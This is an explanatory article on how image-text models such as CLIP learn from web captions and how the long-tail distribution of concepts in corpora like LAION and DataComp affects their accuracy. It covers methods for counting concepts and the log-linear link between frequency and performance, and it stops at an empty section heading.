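# Balancing Object and Co-occurrence Frequencies in Image-Text Pretraining Data

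## How image-text models learn from web captions

An image-text model is a neural network that learns to connect pictures with language by training on a very large number of pictures paired with text. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI presented in 2021. Photo search, automatic image labelling, image generators and chatbots that answer questions about pictures all depend on such models or on the same kind of data. The data comes from web pages and is rarely written for training, so the mix of things in it reflects what people photograph, sell and post. Balancing means changing that mix, before or during training, so that the model gets fewer examples of what is common or more of what is rare.

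### Pairs from the web

Image-text models learn from pairs of one image and one piece of text that belongs to it. In most web datasets the text is alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image, for example for readers who cannot see it. Alt-text is very easy to collect, but its quality varies a great deal. One caption in *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) is the clear description "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen". Another, for a picture of a jellyfish, is a string of hashtags and search terms that also mentions a sea turtle and two signs of the zodiac. When two annotators graded 100 of the dataset's captions, 76.6% fitted their image well.

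Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe a typical way to build such a dataset in *LAION-400M*. They extracted every image with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then dropped texts shorter than five characters, images smaller than 5 kilobytes, and duplicates. They used an existing CLIP model to score how similar each remaining image was to its text, and removed pairs that scored below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples. The dataset therefore contains only pairs that an earlier model already rated as similar.

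Research on balancing keeps returning to the same few corpora:

- CC-3M (Conceptual Captions) has 3.3 million web images with alt-text. Google researchers cleaned the text heavily, even replacing names with general nouns, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor".
- CC-12M has 12.4 million pairs of the same origin. Changpinyo and colleagues loosened the filters and left the text mostly raw, apart from hiding people's names.
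- YFCC-15M has about 15 million photos from the sharing site Flickr. Its parent collection, the subject of *YFCC100M* (2015), holds 99.2 million photos that users uploaded between 2004 and 2014. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, kept only those with a title or description in ordinary English.
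- LAION-400M has 413 million pairs from Common Crawl. A later relative, LAION-2B, has 2.3 billion.
- DataComp is a pool of 12.8 billion alt-text pairs, also from Common Crawl, with a 1.4-billion-pair selection called DataComp-1B.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million of its own image-text pairs and never released them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that this is why most work outside OpenAI relies on LAION and similar open collections.

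Unlike the others, *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is also an experiment. It fixed the model, the training code and the computing budget, and varied only the data. It measured the budget in samples seen, which is the number of image-text pairs processed in training, counting repeats. With a budget of 12.8 billion samples, training goes through a set of 6.4 billion pairs twice and a set of 3.2 billion four times. Under these conditions, a model trained on DataComp-1B reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, while a model of the same size trained on LAION-2B, a larger dataset, reached 73.1%. The two models differed in no important way except their training data.

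### Contrastive training

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write image captions. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words a caption contained, ignoring their order. They then switched to an easier task, called contrastive training, in which the network works out which whole caption goes with which picture. This made learning another four times more efficient.

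The model trains on batches of N image-caption pairs. One neural network, the image encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the text encoder, turns each caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The model scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when the two point in similar directions. Computing this for every image and every caption in the batch gives an N × N grid of similarities, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and mismatched pairs everywhere else.

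Training then adjusts both encoders to make the diagonal stand out. The CLIP loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

Here x_i is the embedding of picture i, y_i is the embedding of its caption, and t is a positive scaling factor that the model also learns. The first fraction turns the similarities between one picture and all the captions, which form a row of the grid, into shares that add up to one, and takes the true caption's share. The second fraction does the same for one caption and all the pictures, which form a column. The loss is zero only if every true pair has a share of one in both directions.

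Three pairs are enough to see it work. Suppose the batch holds two dog photos and a photo of an ocarina (a small clay wind instrument), and the encoders give these made-up similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog in a park" | "an ocarina on a table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo: dog, beach | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| photo: dog, park | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| photo: ocarina | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

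Let t be 10. The first row becomes 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, and raising e to those powers gives 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6. The true caption's share is 20.1 out of 33.9, or 0.59, and the negative logarithm of 0.59 is 0.52. The other two rows give 0.37 and 0.31 by the same steps. Down the columns the values are 0.37, 0.55 and 0.24. The average of all six is 0.39, and that is the loss for this batch. (An encoder that gave every combination the same similarity would score log 3, about 1.10.)

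Most of this loss comes from the dogs, because their two captions are easy to confuse, while the ocarina is easy to match because nothing else in the batch resembles it. What the encoders learn from a photo therefore depends on the other pairs in the batch. The loss also counts every off-diagonal combination as wrong, though a caption for one dog photo may also suit another. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call the assumption behind this "noisy and imperfect".

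Their own method, SigLIP, drops the competition for shares. It treats each cell of the grid as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this picture and this caption belong together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

The label z is 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and b is a learned offset. The offset starts at −10 and t at 10, so in the example above even the true beach pair starts with a score of 10 × 0.30 − 10 = −7, a probability below one in a thousand. This is a sensible starting point because nearly all the cells in a large grid are mismatches.

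Real batches are far larger than three. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs per batch. Zhai and colleagues found that SigLIP clearly outperformed the CLIP loss in batches below about 16,000, and that neither loss improved much beyond about 32,000. The CLIP loss is still in use. The French company Mistral trained *Clipstral* (2026) with it on a pool of 7.6 billion image-text pairs, using roughly 150,000 pairs per step.

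### Zero-shot classification and retrieval

A trained pair of image and text encoders can label images without any training on the labels, which is called zero-shot classification. Each class name is put into a short sentence. The text encoder embeds the sentences, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence is most similar to the picture. For example, if a photo of an ocarina has a similarity of 0.24 with "a photo of an ocarina", 0.27 with "a photo of a flute" and 0.18 with "a photo of a harmonica", the model wrongly labels it a flute. When a model mislabels a rare object, it often picks a similar object with a more common name.

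The sentence around the class name matters because captions in the training data are seldom a single word and a bare name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy from the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5 from averaging over 80 templates. They explain that the procedure works because each training batch is already a classification problem, with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

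Image-text models are usually tested on ImageNet, where the model assigns each photo to one of 1,000 object classes, such as goldfish or ocarina. The score is the percentage of photos classified correctly. In 2021 the best CLIP model scored 76.2%, while the earlier attempt that Radford and colleagues compared it with scored 11.5%. In Mistral's comparison of open models for *Clipstral*, a Meta model has the highest score, 85.2%.

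Retrieval uses the same embeddings for search. Given a caption, the model ranks all the images in a collection by similarity and returns the top one. Given an image, it ranks the captions. The usual measure is Recall@1, the percentage of queries whose top result is correct. Recall@5 and Recall@10 accept a correct item anywhere in the first five or ten. Models are usually tested on COCO, a set of photos of everyday scenes, each with several captions written by people. Finding the image is harder than finding the caption, in part because each caption has only one correct image, while each image has several correct captions. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists a large CLIP model from 2021 at 36.5% for finding the image and 56.3% for finding the caption. The best figures in the *Clipstral* comparison are 61.1% and 80.4%, both from an 8-billion-parameter model by Alibaba.

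COCO's annotators marked only 80 kinds of object, so its scenes are full of people, dogs, tables and cars. A model can do very well on COCO and still fail on thousands of less common objects. Anyone who judges a balancing method by COCO or ImageNet alone may miss its intended effect or its drawbacks.

### Image generators and visual chatbots

Image generators train on the same pairs, but they learn only to produce the picture from the caption. Web alt-text suits them badly because it is "often short, underspecified, and sometimes incorrect" (*Lens*, 2026). Most developers now train on captions that another model has written from the image (*i1*, 2026). *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) used 137 million pairs, with many of the images taken from LAION-2B. A vision-language model rewrote most of the captions, but the developers kept some good original ones so that users could still prompt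 with keywords such as "4k". Rewriting captions doesn't change the images, so a corpus with few photos of ocarinas still has few afterwards, even though the captions may now name more of what is in each photo.

Visual chatbots usually process images with a CLIP-type encoder. In LLaVA, an open model common in research, a small network converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can take in, and the developers then train the combined system on questions and answers about images. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders with and without separate pretraining, as well as designs with no encoder, and found that an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computing. Chatbots may therefore not need a separate contrastive pretraining stage, but all the models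 in the study still learned from web images, with alt-text for the pretrained encoders and machine-written captions for the chatbots.

### Two kinds of skew

Web image-text pairs are uneven in two ways. The first is in how often individual concepts appear. A concept is anything that a caption can name or an image can show. A few concepts, such as "dog", appear in enormous numbers of pairs and form the head of the distribution. Most concepts are rare and form its tail. For example, few people photograph wormsnakes, and fewer still name them in the alt-text. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found this pattern in every corpus they examined, regardless of how it was collected and cleaned.

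The other skew is in co-occurrence, the appearance of two concepts in the same training pair, which depends on what people see together in daily life. A toothbrush often appears with a sink, a mouth or toothpaste, and almost never with a piano. Toothbrushes and pianos can both be common in the data while images of the two together are nearly absent, so fixing the first skew does not fix the second. The second is also much harder to fix by collecting more data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted 21,718 distinct words that appeared often enough in LAION-400M's captions to study. Those words can form about 236 million pairs, most of which describe scenes that people have had no reason to photograph.

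## Counting how often concepts appear

In a labelled dataset, counting dogs means counting the images labelled "dog". Web image-text pairs have no labels, so counting concepts in 400 million of them requires choosing which concepts to look for and how to recognise each one in free text, in images or in both. Three projects have done this at scale, and their choices differ enough that the same concept can get quite different counts.

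### Searching captions and images together

Udandarao and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 datasets used to evaluate image-text models and image generators. The concepts are the class names in 17 classification datasets and the nouns in the captions or prompts of two retrieval datasets and eight image-generation datasets. For example, they took "man" and "hat" from "A man is wearing a hat". Most of the concepts are objects, but some are scenes, such as "abbey", or actions, such as "brushing teeth". They left out concepts with fewer than five test examples. Using concepts from tests let them compare each concept's count with a test score, but they did not count concepts that were missing from the tests.

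They indexed the captions by word, like the index at the back of a book. A language-processing tool, spaCy, picks out the nouns and reduces them to their dictionary form, so that "dogs" and "dog" share an entry. Each entry lists every image-text pair whose caption contains the word. For a concept of several words, the program looks up each word separately and keeps the pairs that appear in all the lists. This is fast but ignores word order, so "A snake crossing the road at night" counts as a hit for "night snake", which is a species.

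Images have no words to index, so Udandarao and colleagues ran RAM++, a pretrained tagging model, over them. RAM++ estimates the probability that an image shows each concept. It also uses a short description of each concept written by GPT-4, for example that a least auklet is a small seabird with a stubby orange bill. The researchers counted a concept as present if its probability was at least 0.7. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 let through too many poor matches, and they preferred to miss some real examples. They also tried CLIP and an object detector called OWL-v2, but both did badly on closely related species and models.

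The matched frequency of a concept c is the number of pairs that both searches find:

$$f(c) = |T(c) \cap I(c)|$$

T(c) is the set of pairs whose caption contains the concept, and I(c) is the set whose image has the tag. Requiring both removes many false hits, such as the night-time snake of another species, but it also misses more real examples. If the caption search finds 80% of the real examples of a concept, the tagger finds 60%, and their misses are unrelated, the intersection contains only 48%.

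### Synonyms and ambiguous words

Searching captions for a fixed word goes wrong in two ways. It misses captions that use another name for the same thing. A sneaker is also called a running shoe or a trainer, and "ATM" is ten times as common in LAION's captions as "cash machine". It also counts captions that use the word for something else, and such ambiguous words are very common among the classes that researchers test on. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) reports that half of ImageNet's word labels also belong to another WordNet concept, and that 38% of its classes share a label with another visual class. "Cairn", for example, is both a pile of stones and a breed of terrier. *Data-Efficient Language-Supervised Zero-Shot Learning with Self-Distillation* (2021) used a stricter test, which requires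 the whole class name to be the same, and found clashes for 1,128 of 22,843 classes.

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, used language models for both problems. They worked only with captions, which for LAION-400M meant downloading about 60 gigabytes of text instead of about 10 terabytes. They asked ChatGPT for each concept's common names, then searched the captions for all of these names by plain string matching. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the search took five hours and returned 400 million captions from LAION-2B.

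Many of those captions were irrelevant. A search for "tiger" also returns tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. The researchers therefore gave Llama-2, an open language model, each caption and a definition of the concept, and asked whether the word in the caption referred to that concept. The result depends heavily on the definition. For example, "Samoyed" is a dog breed in ImageNet, but one of the available definitions describes a people of northwestern Siberia. The researchers downloaded 32 image-text pairs per concept and adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions the filter kept were correct.

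That figure probably makes the method look better than it is, since it comes from the same examples that guided the choice of definitions. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure precision or recall on the full corpus, because nobody has labelled it. They also point out that counting concepts in captions misses anything a photo shows but its caption doesn't mention.

### Finding the object in the picture

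Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, wanted a vocabulary much broader than the test classes because they planned to select training batches by concept. Their dataset, DataConcept, consists of 128 million pairs drawn at random from the DataComp pool. To build the vocabulary, they combined the 4,029 test concepts with labels from RAM++ and from V3Det, a large object-detection dataset, and with 200 rare classes from OpenImages, a labelled photo collection. They then removed duplicates that differed only in plurals, capitals or stray spaces. For synonyms, they compared text embeddings and merged two names only if their cosine similarity was above 0.95, so "tv" and "television" became one concept while "hedgehog" and "porcupine" stayed separate. After they also removed racial and sexual terms, 19,261 candidates remained.

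The longer list made the tagger less reliable. At the old threshold of 0.7, RAM++ gave one photo of a snake more than 50 tags, including over thirty kinds of snake and the moa, an extinct bird. Raising the threshold to 0.8 still left 19 tags on that photo and left many other images with none. Ghosh and colleagues settled on 0.75 and added a second check.

The check uses GroundingDINO, an object detector that draws a box around each thing in an image that matches the words it is given. Given all 19,261 names, it would have detected objects that were not there, so the researchers gave it only the tags that RAM++ had proposed for each image. They ran it on each image at four sizes, kept boxes with a score above 0.27, and merged overlapping boxes that had the same label. On ten small detection tests, chosen because image size affected the results, combining the four sizes raised the average precision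 from 0.42 for the best single size to 0.49, out of a possible 1. The detector is useful but still makes many mistakes.

The 128 million images had at least one box for 12,253 concepts. The other 7,008 candidates were dropped from the vocabulary. Some may really be absent from the images, but Ghosh and colleagues write that their strict thresholds left extremely rare concepts under-represented.

### Three counts of the word "crane"

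The word "crane", which can mean the bird or the building machine, shows where each method goes wrong. The six pairs below are invented. Suppose someone wants to count the bird, and the models make only the mistakes that follow from each method's design.

| Photo | Caption | Udandarao and colleagues | Parashar and colleagues | DataConcept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds in a marsh | "Sandhill crane at dawn" | counts | counts | counts |
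| birds in flight | "Grus grus over the lake" | misses | counts | counts |
| birds in a field | "Our weekend in Spain" | misses | misses | counts |
| building machine | "Tower crane, new offices" | rejects | rejects | counts wrongly |
| building machine | "Crane by the water" | rejects | counts wrongly | counts wrongly |
| portrait of a man | "Stephen Crane, novelist" | rejects | rejects | rejects |

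The bird is in three of the photos, but the matched count of Udandarao and colleagues is one. Their word index finds "crane" in four captions, and the tagger, which has a description of the bird, confirms only the first. The tagger also recognises the birds in the next two photos, but their captions lack the word. A more specific name can make the count less accurate. If the list contained "construction crane", the index would require both words, and neither of the two photos of machines would count.

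Parashar and colleagues would count three pairs, which is the correct total, but from the wrong set of pairs. ChatGPT can supply the Latin name *Grus grus*, and Llama-2 can reject the captions about the offices and the novelist. However, "Crane by the water" seems to describe a bird, and only the photo can show whether it does.

DataConcept would count five. It finds the birds in the Spanish field, which a caption search cannot do. But its clean-up keeps one entry per spelling, and GroundingDINO receives only the word "crane", so it has no basis for rejecting any machines that the tagger lets through.

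### The shape of the tail

All three methods find a long tail of rare concepts. In every corpus that Udandarao and colleagues examined, over two-thirds of the concepts appear at almost negligible frequency relative to the size of the dataset. Parashar and colleagues found a long tail in LAION-400M and LAION-2B using only captions.

DataConcept gives the most detailed picture. It has 486 million boxes for its 12,253 concepts, and this is how they are spread:

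| Boxes per concept | Number of concepts |
|---|---|
| more than 1,000,000 | 86 |
| more than 100,000 | 685 |
| more than 10,000 | 2,670 |
| more than 1,000 | 5,326 |

The most common concept, "man", has 20,974,722 boxes, and the ten most common together have 18% of the total. The median concept has 489, so the rarer half of the vocabulary accounts for at most 3 million boxes, well under 1% of the total. That half excludes the 7,008 candidates with no boxes.

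These are counts of objects, so a photo of five chairs adds five to "chair", whereas Udandarao and colleagues would count it once. Some of the counts look doubtful. "Guy" has 1.6 million boxes, separate from those for "man". "Cocktail table" has 1.54 million, almost as many as "table" with 1.78 million, which suggests that the detector labels many ordinary tables as cocktail tables. Errors of this size make the ranking less precise, but they can't explain the gap between 20 million and 489.

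Udandarao and colleagues also found that concept frequencies correlate across the corpora, despite their different sizes and filters. The correlations range from 0.63, between CC-3M and LAION-400M, to 0.97, between CC-12M and YFCC-15M. The researchers conclude that the web itself has a long tail of rare concepts, which any dataset taken from it will inherit. If they are right, adding a second web corpus to the first mostly adds more examples of the same concepts in similar proportions. The correlations are weaker evidence about rare concepts, because a few very common concepts can largely determine the coefficient when counts are this uneven.

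### Captions that do not match their images

Udandarao and colleagues also used the two searches to estimate how often captions don't match their images. They called a pair misaligned if no concept found in the image was also found in the caption. They then looked at 200 random pairs from four of the corpora and judged for themselves whether the caption was irrelevant to the image.

| Corpus | Misaligned, automatic | Misaligned, by hand |
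|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not checked |
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |

The two columns agree about as well as one could expect with samples of 200. The researchers attribute the high figure for YFCC-15M to the lack of any filter for text quality. Flickr users often give the context of a photo, such as the trip or the occasion, instead of describing what is in it. LAION-400M probably does best because its makers had already filtered it with CLIP.

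Requiring only one shared concept is a weak test of alignment, since a photo of a man, a boat and a tuna passes with the caption "man of the year". Ghosh and colleagues used a stricter test on a million DataConcept pairs, after translating the captions into English, and found the exact name of a detected concept in the alt-text only 3.89% of the time. Accepting synonyms, other word forms and similar spellings raised this to between 10% and 33%, depending on how loose a match they allowed. Their pool is unfiltered, so the figure would presumably be higher for LAION-400M, but the reason for the gap applies there too. Half of the captions in DataConcept have six words or fewer, and few people use them to mention the wall, the chair and the shirt. Counts from captions therefore miss objects that people don't think are worth naming, even though these objects appear in the images.

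### What a count leaves out

Counts are least reliable for the rare concepts that balancing is meant to help. RAM++ is itself a neural network trained on image-text data, and it has probably seen few examples of a rare bird. If it fails to recognise the bird, the count comes out too low and the tail looks longer than it is. Udandarao and colleagues report a frequency of zero for the red-necked grebe in LAION-400M, although 400 million captioned web images very likely include some pictures of this water bird.

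Test results also suggest that the counting missed examples of many zero-count concepts. Models trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 47% to 60% of the test images of concepts with a count of zero, about the same as for concepts with a count between one and ten. A model can sometimes get a class right without having seen it, for instance by ruling out the alternatives, but probably not this often. Udandarao and colleagues therefore leave zero-count concepts out of their main analysis.

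This creates a risk of circularity. Accuracy rises with concept frequency, but part of that relationship could arise because the tagger and the tested models do poorly on the same concepts. Udandarao and colleagues address this well by showing that the relationship also holds when they count from captions alone, without the tagger. The trend is therefore more reliable than the count for any one concept, which is what someone deciding whether to collect more photos of grebes would need.

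Copies also count as new examples. Other researchers removed exact duplicates, near-duplicates and images with almost the same content from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million pairs. A concept with a frequency of 1,000 might have 1,000 different photos, or 20 product shots that each appear on 50 shopping sites.

Even without duplicates, two concepts with the same number of examples can differ greatly in how much of their variety those examples cover. Udandarao and colleagues' list includes both "dog" and "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan". A thousand photos would show the Volvo from every side but leave out most breeds, ages and poses of dogs. Among the concepts with more than 10,000 examples, the researchers found many broad ones like "dog" and many words with several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bar". They suspect that this is why accuracy sometimes dips for the most common concepts.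 Grouping images by how similar they look avoids ambiguous words, but the groups don't correspond to concepts that anyone chose.

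## How accuracy depends on concept frequency

Udandarao and colleagues plotted the test scores of 34 models against concept counts. In almost every case, accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency. Going from 10 examples to 100 raises accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so steady gains take exponentially more data. The paper's title states that frequency "determines" performance, which is stronger than the evidence supports. The trend holds well for averages over many concepts but poorly for single ones, and rare concepts differ from common ones in more than their counts.

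### Measuring the trend

The researchers tested ten CLIP-type models: two trained on CC-3M, two on CC-12M, three on YFCC-15M and three on LAION-400M. Some use a ResNet, an older kind of image network, and others use a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized Vision Transformer with 16 × 16 pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a larger one with smaller patches. The tests covered 17 classification sets, including ImageNet and sets of birds, flowers, aircraft and textures, and two retrieval sets, COCO and Flickr-1K. For image generation, the researchers compared the results of 24 models with the concept counts in a fifth corpus, LAION-Aesthetics.

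Each plot shows the model's average score on test examples of a concept against the logarithm of that concept's matched frequency. Individual concepts scatter widely, so the researchers divided the horizontal axis into bins, averaged the scores within each bin and left out bins with very few concepts. They then computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line.

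The trend held when the details of the test changed. It appeared with bare class names, with "A photo of a {label}" and with the average of 80 templates. In retrieval, it appeared in both directions for Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10. The correlations stayed significantly positive at all three thresholds tried for the image tagger. SLIP and CyCLIP, two variants of contrastive training that aim at better generalisation, showed the same trend.

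### The price of ten more points

A line of this kind has the form

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

where f is the concept's frequency and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. To gain Δ points, the frequency has to grow by a factor of 10 to the power Δ/b. Udandarao and colleagues list the average accuracy in each frequency bin, so b is easy to estimate. The last two columns below come from a straight line fitted through the four averages in each row.

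| ViT-B/16 trained on | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold | Data for ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.2 | 12 times |
| CC-12M | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.8 | 8 times |
| YFCC-15M | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.2 | 25 times |
| LAION-400M | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.0 | 46 times |

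For LAION-400M, ten more points of accuracy take about 46 times as much data (10 to the power 10/6.0). A concept with 100 examples would need about 4,600, and another ten points would take more than 200,000. The line is only an approximation. In the LAION-400M row, the last step adds 9.4 points and the two steps before it add 4.6 on average, so ten more points take about 12 times the data for common concepts and about 150 times for rare ones.

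The table also shows that example count alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. Models reach 52% accuracy on concepts with one to ten examples in LAION-400M, but only 39% on concepts with thousands of examples in CC-3M. The rows compare different concepts, because the same concept usually falls into a higher bin in a larger corpus. Still, a gap this large probably also means that a model learns much of what it needs for a rare object from pictures of other things. A figure like "10,000 examples per concept" from one corpus therefore probably won't apply to another.

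Udandarao and colleagues leave open how model size affects the slope, but it seems to have little effect in their three LAION-400M models. The slope is 6.1 points for ViT-B/32, 6.0 for ViT-B/16 and 5.9 for ViT-L/14, while accuracy in the rarest bin rises from 46% to 59%. The larger models are more accurate by about the same amount at every frequency.

### Two controls

A frequent concept is more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could explain the trend. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M. They removed the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's test photos and tested a ViT-B/32 trained on the remaining 150 million. Its scores were much lower overall, but the linear trend remained. The control is somewhat weaker for the other classification sets, which differ a good deal from ImageNet.

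The second control used SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million pairs with machine-made captions and images and a deliberately different mix of concepts from the web. A ViT-B/16 trained on it also showed the log-linear trend. This is useful evidence because the concepts that are common in SynthCI-30M are not simply the ones people photograph most. But the image generator had learned from web images, and it presumably drew concepts that are rare on the web badly. Neither control addresses the possibility that rare concepts are harder to recognise.

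### Rare classes in familiar tests

Parashar and colleagues, who counted concepts only in captions, found the same dependence on ImageNet. CLIP's average accuracy is between 60% and 80%, depending on the model, but it is below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION. Parashar and colleagues could not count concepts in the training data of CLIP and MetaCLIP, but both did badly on the classes that are rare in LAION. This fits the finding that the same concepts are rare across web corpora.

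They then split each of nine classification tests into the rarest 20% of classes and the rest. These are the results for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M:

| Test | Other 80% of classes | Rarest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 65.0% | 23.9% |
| Birds | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Flowers | 70.0% | 50.6% |
| Aircraft | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Cars | 81.1% | 72.9% |
| Pets | 87.4% | 83.5% |
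| Textures | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Food | 80.4% | 82.5% |

The satellite dataset has only ten classes, so its "rarest 20%" is two classes. Parashar and colleagues attribute the missing trend for textures to ambiguous labels, such as "dotted" and "polka dotted" as separate classes. They don't list food as an exception, but its rare classes do no worse than its common ones. Accuracy is under 19% even on the more common aircraft models, so something other than rarity makes them hard.

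### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues built the Let It Wag! test from 290 of the least frequent of their 4,029 concepts to see how models do on the tail alone. Many are bird species, such as Cassin's finch, or aircraft, such as the MD-11. Others are snakes, fungi, dog breeds and household objects such as a letter opener. The median concept has a matched frequency of 97.5 in LAION-400M. A few are much more common (partridge has 9,489), and at least three have a count of zero, although the researchers meant to exclude such concepts.

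The images came from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and Bing, and only those from after January 2023 were kept, to reduce overlap with training data. An image network flagged outliers and near-copies for removal, people checked the remaining images by hand, and a second pass removed duplicates the first had missed. This left about 130,000 images, with the same number for every concept.

All 40 CLIP-type models that the researchers tested did worse on it than on ImageNet. The paper puts the drop at up to 20 points, but its own full results include larger ones:

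| Model and training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unrefined DataComp pool | 57.8% | 21.0% | 36.8 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 67.0% | 39.1% | 27.9 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| SO400M, Google's private WebLI data | 83.4% | 67.3% | 16.1 |
| ViT-H/14, DataComp filtered by a trained network | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

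When the researchers plotted Let It Wag! accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the higher-capacity models had a slope of 1.58, meaning that each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. They concluded that larger models were closing the gap. The LAION-2B results are consistent with this, since the largest model beats the smallest by 13.5 points on ImageNet and 21.8 on Let It Wag!. But the gap barely narrows for the LAION-400M models, where going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 adds 12.5 points on ImageNet and 13.7 on Let It Wag!. The slope is probably steeper partly because a model near 80% on ImageNet has less left to gain there. The choice of data also seems to matter, because the two models in the last two rows have the same ImageNet score but differ by almost five points on the rare concepts.

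### Image generators

The evidence for image generators is weaker. Udandarao and colleagues generated four images per prompt and mostly scored them automatically. Their main plots use an aesthetics score, which estimates how attractive an image is, not whether it shows the right concept. They also used CLIP to score how well each image matched its prompt, which is circular because CLIP itself is poor at rare concepts. The trend with these scores is log-linear but less pronounced than for recognition. Trends in human ratings from an earlier benchmark were inconsistent.

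They therefore ran a small human study. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of 360 people listed in Wikidata, chosen across a range of frequencies, and six volunteers judged whether each image matched a real photo of the person, answering yes, somewhat or no. The score again rose with the logarithm of how often the person's name appears in LAION-Aesthetics captions. This is the cleanest result for generators, but it covers only one model and one kind of concept.

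The researchers also compared 25 of the rarest Let It Wag! concepts with 25 very common ones. For each generated image, they found the most similar real photo in a gallery and checked whether it showed the right concept. The success rate was 8 to 13 points lower for the rare concepts, depending on the generator. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) needs no list of concept names. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks images down into recurring visual features, to measure how strongly each feature appears in natural images and in the output of four generators. Features that are frequent in natural images tend to appear about as strongly in generated ones, while rare features show larger mismatches, especially those that the generators suppress.

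*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates how many training images a generator needs before it can recognisably imitate a face or an art style. For three models, the threshold was between 200 and 600 images. A threshold is still compatible with a smooth line. If each concept becomes recognisable at its own count, some at 50 images and others at 5,000, the average over many concepts will rise gradually.

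Some failures have more to do with the name than with the object. In tests by Parashar and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL got the colours of a "bank swallow" wrong, and DALL-E 3 gave the "thorn apple", a flower, extra thorns. Both generators drew them correctly when given the more common names, "sand martin" and "datura". Stable Diffusion XL and the chatbot LLaVA 1.5 failed on all the rare concepts that Parashar and colleagues sampled. These systems date from 2023 and today's are much better, so the examples show the kind of mistake more than how large the problem is now.

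### Averages and single concepts

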